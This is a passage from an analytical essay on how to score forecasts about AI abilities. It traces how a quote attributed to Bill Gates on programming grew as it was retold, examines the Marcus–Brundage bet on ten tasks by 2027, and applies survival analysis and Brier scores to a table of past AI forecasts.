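Windows Central, relying on the Spanish-language outlet El Cabildo, credited an interview with the French radio station France Inter. La Razón's *Bill Gates revela el empleo que la IA no podrá reemplazar* credited the same interview via a site called Leravi. The Hans India's *Bill Gates* cited The Economic Times and Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show*, the Vietnamese site Soha's *Bill Gates* added Reuters, and Novyny.LIVE's *Bill Gates names the profession AI will never replace* credited The Valley Vanguard. If the outlets copied one another, these articles may amount to a single source, and the forecast may be less well confirmed than their number suggests.

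Gates did give France Inter an interview in 2025. He talked to the presenter Léa Salamé about his memoir, *Source Code*, and told her that AI scared him too. He also discussed AI tutors, medical research and the free time that higher productivity might bring. Summaries of the interview include these points but nothing about programming staying human for a century. They may have left it out, but no recording or transcript containing the sentence has been found, so the forecast is unverified. That doesn't show it was invented, since Gates may have said something like it on France Inter or elsewhere.

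Several retellings, including those in The Hans India and Journals of India, quote Gates's line about being scared. Someone who retold the story evidently knew the real interview, and the quote makes the rest of the story sound more reliable than it may be.

One of the quotations has a particularly doubtful origin. La Razón prints a first-person passage about learning to program, apparently as Gates's own words, in which the speaker recalls that his greatest advances came from creative leaps rather than from following rules. Journals of India has nearly the same passage, but there the speaker is the article's author, drawing on "my own experience as a web editor". The Hans India puts "creative leap" in quotation marks and attributes it to Gates. It is unclear who copied whom, but the anecdote may have been the web editor's and later misattributed to Gates.

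Another line attributed to Gates also appears in different forms. Red Hot Cyber ended an article by saying, in its own words, that true ingenuity can't be codified, "Not today, nor in a hundred years", and added that Gates had emphasised this. dev.ua's *Some things just can't be coded* puts almost the same words in quotation marks as its headline. Kenh14's *Dự đoán "giật mình" của Bill Gates về nghề nghiệp* gives a different, first-person version, in which Gates believes that humans will still be fully in control of programming in 100 years. The quotation marks may have come later than the paraphrase, so the quotations may be weaker evidence of what Gates said than direct quotations normally are.

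### How the claim grew

Early versions of the forecast did not mention a hundred years. In March 2025, La Nación's *La profesión que la inteligencia artificial jamás podrá reemplazar, según Bill Gates* reported that Gates considered programming irreplaceable, but only "de momento" ("for now"). On the same day, the newspaper ran *Las profesiones que estarían llegando a su fin, según Bill Gates*, which listed programming among four professions that he thought might be coming to an end. An assessment of Gates's forecast about programming could therefore depend on which article it used.

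In May 2025, The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates reveals which careers AI can’t replace* named programmers, biologists and energy experts as safe because their work needs creativity and intuition that "current AI systems" cannot fully replicate. The article describes AI as of 2025 and does not predict how long this limitation will last.

The list of three jobs may have started as career advice rather than a forecast that machines would never do the work. El Cronista traced it to Gates's blog, where he reportedly named programming, biology and energy as the fields he would lean towards if he were choosing a career now. In another article, El Cronista credited the list to an interview with The Indian Express, so its origin is unclear.

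One of the earliest versions to mention a century is *AI Will Never Do This Job* (2025), published on 3 July. The hundred years appear only in its headline, while the text says programming is unlikely to be fully automated "anytime soon". Five days later, Infobae's *Bill Gates revela la única profesión que la inteligencia artificial no podrá* (2025) included the century in the article itself. A Windows Central headline then extended it to "centuries later", though the article still gave 100 years.

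The claim also spread beyond programming. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can't Think Creatively Even After 100 Years* extends the forecast to creativity in general. In the article, the hundred years apply only to replacing programmers, and Gates's remarks about AI lacking imagination are in the present tense. The Bridge Chronicle's *Bill Gates Says AI Won’t Replace This Job Even in 100 Years* applied the forecast to teaching instead. Yet Gates had told Fallon in early 2025 that many jobs in education could become obsolete within ten years, according to eWeek's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Many Doctors, Teachers Within 10 Years* (2025).

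These changes matter because each version gets a different verdict:

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't replace programmers for now | Only evidence about the AI of 2025 | No deadline, so later progress can't refute it |
| AI won't fully replace programmers within 100 years | The end of programming as a human job before 2125 | Pending |
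| Programming will stay 100% human for 100 years | AI doing any of the work | Taken literally, false when it appeared, since AI already wrote and debugged code |
| AI won't think creatively for 100 years | A new and useful product made by AI, or nothing, if "think" refers to the process | Refuted for products, with no agreed test for the process |

Doubt about who made a forecast causes a different problem from doubt about its wording. A claim with no known author can still turn out true or false, but its score can't be used to assess anyone's judgement. If a scorer treats the forecast as Gates's, made with 95% confidence, and AI replaces programmers before 2125, he gets a Brier score of 0.9025 for something he may never have said. Leaving it out would make his record look better than it should if he did say it.

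People who retold Gates's forecast removed "for now", added a century and widened the subject, and each change made him sound more confident. Bold forecasts probably also spread more widely than careful ones. Anyone who gathers expert forecasts from headlines will therefore tend to find that experts are overconfident, even if much of the overconfidence comes from the headline writers. Hut's forecast doesn't have this problem because he acknowledged it, in writing, to the reporter who had first quoted it.

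### What Gates said on record

A few weeks after the hundred-years story began to spread, Gates told CNN that AI could not yet do the most complex coding. He said people in the field disagreed about whether this ability would come within a year or two or was "more like ten years away". Fortune reported the interview in *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises' even him* (Coacci, 2025).

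Gates was describing other people's opinions, and the longest estimate he mentioned was ten years, a tenth of the period attributed to him. As a rough comparison of the two claims, suppose those who expected slower progress gave AI a 50% chance of mastering complex coding within ten years, and the same chance in each later decade if it had not yet succeeded. The chance of AI still failing after a century would then be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A forecaster who was 95% sure that AI would still fail after a century would have to put its chance of success at only about 0.5% per decade.

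Gates could have believed both claims, since people might keep the job of programmer after AI could do the hardest parts. But the hundred-years story gives AI's lack of creativity as the reason, which is hard to reconcile with taking seriously the idea that AI might do the most complex coding within two years. Microsoft's *A conversation with Bill Gates*, in which he discusses the memoir with Brad Smith, the company's president, also casts doubt on the story. Its introduction includes the line that there is "no upper bound to how good it gets", probably spoken by Gates, though the page does not name the speaker.

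By 2026 Gates was saying close to the opposite of the forecast. In an August interview with the New York Times, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that coding was the subject he knew best and that the abilities of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him. He said these systems were now "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Technology had truly stunned him only twice before, when he first saw a graphical user interface in 1980 and when he saw a demonstration in 2022 of what became ChatGPT.

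In October, Gates told The Observer that his own programming skills had become obsolete by the end of 2025, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder, believes his programming skills became obsolete*. As a boy he had wanted to be the best programmer in the world. When asked whether any person could still achieve that, he said that day had long passed.

Gates may still have made the forecast. He also told the Times that recent improvements in AI had far surpassed his expectations, so he may have been more sceptical in 2025 than his CNN remarks suggest. If he did make the forecast, he had abandoned the reasoning behind it within about six months.

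His interview with The Observer also contains an opposite forecast with a time limit. Infobae's *Mis habilidades de programación quedaron obsoletas* (2026) reports that he expects the next five years to be especially productive for mathematicians, who will combine their own thinking with AI's. He thinks that within the next 20 years AI will surpass people at mathematics, biological simulation and engineering design, and take over making advances in those fields. This forecast could be confirmed at any time, but it can't be proved wrong until 2046. Because its speaker, newspaper and date are known, it is much easier to score than the forecast he is better known for.

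### Programming in 2026

Gates's opinion of Claude Code is an informed impression, not a test result. He has not worked as a programmer for decades, so being better than him is a lower standard than being better than a good professional. His remark that nobody can now become the world's best programmer is a much stronger claim, and he gave no measurements to support it. He was also campaigning at the time for new taxes and limits on AI, and the case for them is more urgent if AI is very capable.

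Companies' figures have other weaknesses. Windows Central mentions a claim by Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that AI was doing up to 50% of the company's work. Salesforce sells AI products, "up to 50%" could mean much less, and the figure covers work in general, not code. Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI wouldn't show who decided what to build, rejected bad attempts and checked the result. AI could write 90% of the code while a person made every important decision.

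Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean to check Fermat's Last Theorem, which is strong evidence against the idea that people have to write the code themselves. But the agents did not have to work out what the code should prove, because mathematicians had already supplied the theorem and its proof.

Lean also makes supervision unusually easy, because the goal is stated exactly. Most programs have no such statement, so a hospital's booking system can run without errors and still be useless to the staff. Kenh14 makes this argument in its account of why Gates supposedly thought programmers were safe. Programmers have to decide on a system's structure, security and running costs, and some faults appear only when millions of people use it. The argument is sensible, whoever first made it. It suggests that AI will take longer to replace programmers than to write good code, but not that it will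 take a hundred years.

Better evidence about AI's coding ability still wouldn't settle a claim about a profession, because whether AI can program, whether companies use it and whether programmers lose their jobs are separate questions. The meaning of "programmer" may also change. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and the job disappeared even though the work is still done. Programmers could instead keep their title but stop writing code. The Express Tribune already listed supervising AI systems as one reason programmers would stay in demand. If one person who tells an AI what to build counts as a programmer, the forecast could remain true after almost any improvement in AI.

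A government could also make the forecast come true by law. In August 2026 Gates proposed "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would keep for people even if AI or robots could do them. Some would be reserved permanently, and others only long enough to protect workers who can't realistically change careers. He gave childcare and jury service as examples of things people are clearly better suited for, and told Axios that even "a very extreme form" of the policy could initially reserve no more than 40% of jobs (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, 2026). If programming were reserved, it might still be a human profession in 2125, but that wouldn't show that machines lacked creativity.

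## The Marcus–Brundage bet on creative work by the end of 2027

In a bet published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus predicted that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by 31 December 2027, and Miles Brundage took the other side. Marcus is a scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI. Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort the tasks into three levels of difficulty:

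- **Ordinary adults (four tasks).** Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters without making anything up. Do the same for a new novel. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Experts (two tasks).** Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
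- **The most capable people (four tasks).** Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come "with little or no human involvement". None of the other seven tasks has this condition.

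If AI manages eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it doesn't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome. The judges have broad discretion and can take months.

A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, even if no AI has done it yet. Marcus and Brundage put the limit at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

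### What the stakes imply

Let p be the chance that AI manages at least eight tasks. Brundage gains $2,000 with probability p and loses $20,000 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%.

The bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks AI has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding. Marcus needs only about a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so he could have accepted these terms while expecting to lose. According to a note added to the bet, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

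Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner decides where all $22,000 goes. The break-even point stays the same if each would otherwise have given his own stake to a charity he liked, because Brundage then trades control of $20,000 for a chance p of controlling $22,000. That trade is fair when p is 10/11, or about 91%. But they say the bet is meant to contribute to public discussion rather than to make money, so 91% is only a rough guide to what Brundage believed.

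Few outsiders were that confident. At one point the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance, based on 54 forecasters. If that estimate was right, he could expect to lose about $16,000. The 17% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.69 if he wins and 0.03 if he loses. A forecast of 91% would score 0.01 if he wins and 0.83 if he loses.

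### Terms written for Elon Musk

Marcus had already tried to get Elon Musk to bet. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's optimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2024 Musk made a stronger claim, that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* recounts that he offered to bet against that too, and that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk had not accepted when Marcus wrote *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, which lists more things Marcus doubted AI could do by the end of 2025.

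The ten tasks come from two of Marcus's earlier lists, one for AGI and one for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. He and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The prize-level tasks probably come from the second list, since a machine smarter than any human should match the best writers and scientists.

In *Links For January 2025*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agreed with others about the bet that "Miles let Gary off too easily". He argued that Marcus often sounds as if modern AI were mostly hype, but can win this bet merely because AI has not reached the level of a Nobel or Pulitzer prize. That criticism is fair if people treat the bet as a test of Marcus's general scepticism, but the bet is still a reasonable test of Brundage's optimism, because he accepted the tasks and gave ten-to-one odds on them.

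### Prize-level quality without the prize

The bet sensibly requires work of prize calibre rather than an actual prize. John Kennedy Toole wrote *A Confederacy of Dunces* in the 1960s, failed to find a publisher and died in 1969. The novel came out in 1980 and won the Pulitzer the next year. If the standard were winning a prize, the novel would have failed it for well over a decade, even though it was good enough all along.

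"Calibre" is vague, though. Some prizewinners are much better than others, and the bet doesn't specify whether AI has to match a typical winner or only the weakest.

The Pulitzers for books published in 2027 will be awarded in spring 2028. The bet's judges could wait for them but would probably learn little about AI, since the fiction prize is for American authors and it is hard to count a program as one. They could instead run a blind evaluation, asking critics and former Pulitzer jurors to rank new AI-written books among recent submissions they had not yet read. The comparison books could not be well-known winners, because the readers would recognise them. The evaluation would also need more than a few books and readers, since good critics often disagree.

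The experiment in which experts preferred a specially trained ChatGPT used only short passages, so it is weak evidence about whole books. Non-fiction may be harder for AI than fiction, because prizewinning non-fiction often depends on interviews and on papers that nobody has digitised. An AI working alone might be unable to conduct the interviews or read the papers.

The Academy gives its writing awards to films, so a screenplay can't win until someone has made the film, which often takes years. A script that AI finished in late 2027 would have practically no chance of an Oscar before the judges decided the bet. The judges could decide without an Oscar, since film producers judge scripts on the page all the time. Professional script readers could compare AI screenplays with unproduced human ones, without knowing which were which. Their readings can't fully predict whether a script would win,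 because some of what makes a film good comes from the actors and the director.

Even some people who expect very fast progress are unsure about scripts. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) think AI will surpass almost all human intellectual work within a few years. They gave it an 85% chance of writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases by the end of 2027, one of the tasks in the bet. They gave it a 70% chance of writing a film script roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film by early 2028, though most big-budget films come nowhere near winning an Oscar for their writing.

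**Discoveries.** A discovery made in late 2027 could win a Nobel Prize in October 2028 at the earliest, and the committees usually wait much longer. Geoffrey Hinton won in 2024 for work he did in the 1980s. Einstein never received a Nobel for general relativity. The science prizes also go to people, so an AI could not win one under its own name.

Judges could instead ask whether other laboratories had reproduced the result and whether leading scientists in the field thought it deserved a Nobel. "Paradigm-shifting" is harder to check by the deadline because it means that other scientists have changed how they think or work. A discovery made in December 2027 might qualify before anyone could tell.

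They would also have to decide whose discovery it was. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had chosen that problem and designed AlphaFold to solve it. Marcus and Brundage made their bet two months after the prize, so they presumably did not think AlphaFold had already completed this task.

The AI proofs of autumn 2026 raise the same difficulty. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but it would be odd to say that solving a Millennium Prize problem was beneath Nobel calibre. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a doubtful case for the bet because Levent Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems to have needed less human involvement, though that is disputed. I doubt either proof is paradigm-shifting yet.

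The cost rule complicates all three creative tasks. It allows ten person-weeks of effort, enough time for a good editor to rewrite much of a novel. That effort is presumably meant for setting up the system, not improving its prose, and the judges would need to see records of who did what. They may also have to commission the work themselves if nobody has tried a task. Trying all ten tasks at the full computing budget would cost $10 million, compared with the $22,000 at stake, and the terms don't specify who would pay.

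### Which tasks AI needs to win

Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks are creative (the books, screenplays and discoveries), so AI must complete at least one of them for him to win. The table shows how many combinations of tasks would give Brundage a win.

| Creative tasks done (of 3) | Other tasks needed (of 7) | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, which is impossible | 0 |
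| 1 | All 7 | 3 |
| 2 | At least 6 | 24 |
| 3 | At least 5 | 29 |

The 56 combinations are not equally likely, so these counts aren't probabilities. But they show that a win for Brundage would refute the forecast that AI will do none of the three creative tasks by the end of 2027. A win would not necessarily mean that AI can write a great book, because AI could fail both the books and the screenplays and still reach eight with a scientific discovery and the seven other tasks.

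This makes Brundage's odds look bolder still. Even if AI were certain to do all seven of the other tasks, he would need a 91% chance that it does at least one of the three creative tasks. If the three were independent, each would need a chance of about 55%, because 1 − 0.45³ is about 0.91. They probably aren't independent, since a system that can write a superb novel can probably write a superb screenplay. If so, the chances would have to be higher.

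A win for Marcus would be much weaker evidence about AI's creativity. AI could do all three creative tasks and Marcus would still win if it failed three of the others, several of which require near-perfect reliability. A single invented case spoils a legal brief. For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage later suggested a test in which AI would have to correctly convert all the proofs from 20 papers in different areas. A system that converted each one correctly 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time. Claude's conversion of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that AI can convert a very hard proof, but not that it would convert all 20 correctly.

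The final result therefore can't show whether Marcus was right about creative work. The judges would have to rule on each task separately to settle that.

### Progress so far

At New Year 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of the year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Traders on a prediction market were less sure. According to *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, at one point in 2025 they gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year.

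A year later, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks "(or maybe any)". Taylor also graded Marcus's forecast correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly check of other people's forecasts, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Neither is on the panel. Based on Marcus's wording, AI would have needed to solve between four and eight more tasks in the remaining two years.

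Marcus forecast in the same post that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he says the same about 2027 in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He and Brundage had agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so he evidently expects to win. Brundage still sounded confident in 2025. Taylor quotes him as expecting, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Brundage wasn't talking about the bet, though, and an AI could be superhuman in most respects without being able to write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

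By December 2026 Marcus's count was a year old. The advances in mathematics and programming since then bear mainly on the tasks involving discoveries, proofs and code. There is less evidence about long creative works made with little human help. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checked in the middle of the year whether AI had met a similar standard, which was to make an original text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play and as good as the admired *Counterfeit Monkey*. Sol and Fable, the two AI models the forecaster consulted, agreed that AI clearly hadn't, though this was an opinion rather than a test result. The forecaster also mentioned visual novels on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, but suspected that most had taken more human work than one prompt. The judges of the bet will face the same doubt about how much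 human work went into any AI-written book.

The bet is still pending. Because the judges can take months after the deadline, the result may not come until well into 2028.

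## What the cases share and why they resist a common score

The table lists the main fixed-term forecasts from the eight cases in the order they were made. For each forecast that failed, it gives the share of the term that had passed when it failed.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | What would refute it | Stated confidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy: no program will beat him at chess | 1968 | 1978 | Losing a match | Even-money bet | Held |
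| Shogi programs will need 50 years to reach 1-dan | 1974 | 2024 | A 1-dan program | None | Refuted by 1995, after at most 21 of 50 years (42%) |
| Kasparov: no computer will beat a grandmaster | January 1988 | End of 1999 | A win over a grandmaster | "No way" | Refuted after 10 months of 12 years (7%) |
| Hut: humans will stay ahead at Go | 1997 | 2097 | Not specified | "May be" | Refuted after 19 of 100 years (19%) |
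| Tromp: no program will beat him at Go | 1997 | End of 2010 | Losing a match | $1,000 bet | Held |
| Frey and Osborne: machines are unlikely to replace creative workers | 2013 | 2023 or 2033 | Full automation of the job | 96.2% for writers | Held for ten years, pending for twenty |
| Median researcher in the AI Impacts survey: AI will be unable to write a bestseller | 2016 | 2026 | A lab being able to do it within a year | 90% | Unscorable without a test |
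| Lee: AI will still struggle with creativity | 2021 | 2041 | Not specified | "Likely" | Pending on the stricter readings |
| Superforecasters: no AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | End of 2025 | A gold-medal score | 97.7% | Refuted after about 33 of 38 months (87%) |
| Tao: FrontierMath will resist AI for "several years" | November 2024 | November 2027, if "several" means three | AI solving nearly all the problems | None | Refuted after 22 of 36 months (61%) |
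| Marcus: AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | A ruling by judges | A bet at ten to one in his favour | Pending |
| Attributed to Gates: programming will stay a human job | 2025 | 2125 | The end of the profession | None | Unscorable as his, since the attribution is unverified |

Five of these forecasts failed, two held, three are pending, and nobody can score the other two.

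A forecast can fail early in its term and still last longer than one that held. Hut's hundred-year forecast lasted 19 years, while Levy's and Tromp's held for their full terms of ten and thirteen years. Hut would have been right if he had said fifteen years.

### Counting forecasts that are still pending

Five of the seven settled forecasts failed, but that 71% failure rate leaves out the pending ones. Suppose ten people make twenty-year forecasts on the same day, and three have failed by year five. The failure rate among settled forecasts is then 100%, because none can succeed until year twenty. The final rate could be anything from 30% to 100%, depending on how the other seven turn out.

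Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as someone was observing them. The standard formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share of forecasts that survive to time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each time up to t at which forecasts fail. Here n is the number still running just before that time, and d is the number that fail then. For the ten forecasts above, the answer is simply 70% after five years. The formula becomes more useful when people make their forecasts at different times. Suppose four of the ten are only three years old:

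1. In year two of their terms, all ten are running and one fails, so 9/10 survive.
2. The four recent forecasts leave the calculation after year three, because nobody knows yet how they will do in year four.
3. In year four, five are left and one fails, so 4/5 of those survive.
4. In year five, four are left and one fails, so 3/4 of those survive.

The estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54%. Counting only settled forecasts would give 0%, and counting every forecast that has not failed would give 70%.

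The formula can't give an estimate for year twenty if no forecast is that old. If 70% survive the first five years and the failure rate stays the same, 24% (0.7⁴) will reach year twenty. More will survive if the worst forecasts fail first, and fewer will if AI progress is speeding up. The method also assumes that new forecasts resemble older ones at the same age. That is doubtful here, because ChatGPT appeared in the second year of Lee's forecast, while at the same point in Levy's the programs were too weak to be worth playing.

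Published scores have a related problem, since questions about the near future are resolved first. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored forecasts when only 69 of 111 questions had clear answers. In the 2022 tournament that asked about Olympiad gold, 38 of 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that accuracy on those questions did not correlate with any particular view of long-term risks. Good short-range forecasters may be no better than others at forecasting 2041.

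### Missing probabilities and undefined abilities

Only three of the twelve forecasts in the table come with a percentage. Among the seven settled ones, only the superforecasters gave one, so anyone who wants an average Brier score has to invent the other six. The average for the seven is 0.65 if "no way", "may be" and a willingness to bet are all read as 95% confidence, and 0.39 if they are all read as 60%.

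A forecast is harder to repair when it doesn't define the ability it covers. Lee's forecast is already false on one reading of "creativity" and has no agreed test on another. Forecasts can be much more precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast resolves when over half of the institute's panel agree that such a system exists.

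Precise questions can be harder to understand, however, and a forecast is not much use if the forecaster misread the question. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that people answering another of the panel's questions had probably misread it because it was long and complicated. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. titotal suggested asking people directly how likely they think AI progress is, and keeping the scorable questions separate.

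### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern called the AI effect. After Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov, Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought, and the reporter who had interviewed Hut changed his mind about what a win at Go would show.

In a recent example, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up on ForecastBench, its test of how well language models predict real events. If so, Silver's forecast failed with most of the 10–15 years remaining.

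A writer at the newsletter Telling the Future thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the same writer thinks AI is close, and considers hard-to-quantify judgement less important to forecasting than before. The writer reasonably argues that people often use judgement as a short cut, while AI has time to look up how often similar things have happened. However, the writer came to this view only after AI had nearly caught up.

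The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives one leading system a p-value of 0.41, which means that the data can't distinguish it from the superforecasters, but doesn't prove that they are equally good. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. The company has an obvious interest, but it is criticizing the test, not redefining forecasting. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

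A machine's success can show that a task needed less imagination or judgement than people thought, but a scorer still has to apply the forecaster's original criterion. Otherwise, Kasparov could say that no computer has ever really beaten a grandmaster.

### Human help

A forecast about whether AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to score against the actual proof, because Levent Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking explicitly about assistance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann proof seems to meet that criterion regardless of how the credit is divided.

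If it does, the experts' 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is quite good. Yet the proof came fourteen years before the deadline, and few of them can have expected it in 2026. They score well because they chose the right side of 50%, but the score doesn't measure how slow they thought progress would be.

### Which forecasts people repeat

Newspapers and magazines were still quoting Hut's hundred-year forecast nearly two decades later. The Foresight Exchange's forecast from the same summer, "60% by 2020", was much better, but hardly anyone remembers it, perhaps because a probability is less interesting to quote.

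The selection can also favour forecasts that overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 the site had settled five of eleven, and only one had come true, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The other four had all overestimated AI, including Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Readers of that site would conclude that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what they would conclude from Hut and Kasparov. Neither collection can show how often forecasters in general are wrong, and nor can the twelve forecasts in the table, since most were included because they were famous or well documented.

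Surveys and tournaments avoid this problem if they publish every answer, including the boring ones.

### Failures with a common cause

The five failures in the table have about two causes. The forecasts by Hut, the superforecasters and Tao failed because of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples or practice. Kasparov's forecast and the one about shogi failed because of programs that relied mainly on search.

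How much a series of failed forecasts reveals about the forecasters depends on whether the skills they forecast are related. Suppose ten people each give AI a 10% chance of acquiring a different skill by a deadline. If they are right and the skills are unrelated, the chance that AI acquires all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten skills depend on whether a single technique works, the chance is 10%. Ten failed forecasts would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence in the first case, but no more informative than one in the second.

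A forecaster can identify the cause these cases share and still get the date wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra extrapolated the computing power available for training AI and forecast artificial general intelligence around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with identifying what would drive progress, but now considers her date about twenty years too late.

A shared cause of error does not excuse every forecaster. Levy's forecast about Go relied on the argument from tacit knowledge, as did Frey and Osborne's about creative work, so one mistake weakened forecasts on two subjects.

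### Armstrong and Sotala's database

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Most were forecasts that AI would arrive, whereas the forecasts in this report are that AI will lack an ability for a set number of years.

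Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year, using the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. He had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" was a range, which puts the date fifteen years away, or an end date, which puts it thirty years away.

The predicted dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Over a third fell about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check before the forecaster retires. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

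The dates of fifteen predictions had passed, and all fifteen had necessarily failed, because nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. The other 80 were still pending, so this was the same counting problem, except that here only the over-optimistic predictions could be scored.

Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data:

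| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do look different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table also can't show which group was right.

Two years after the first paper, and before Grace found the error, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding about experts and added five case studies. In one, leading computer scientists proposed in 1955 that ten people could make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improvement in a summer. They had built computers and programs, and their plan was sensible, but their prediction was badly wrong. In another, the philosopher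 Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade, so trusting the side with more AI expertise would have been a mistake.

Even that verdict depends on when it is made. Armstrong and colleagues also credited Dreyfus with claiming that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. In 2014 the claim looked perceptive, but language models now routinely handle such ambiguity.

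They also distinguish problems that need "grind", which enough work and money will solve, from problems that need "insight", or a new idea. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis. Progress by grind is much easier to predict. Computer chess was mostly grind after about 1980, which helps explain how Levy could name the year of Kasparov's defeat and still be so wrong about Go.

### Whether experts underestimate progress

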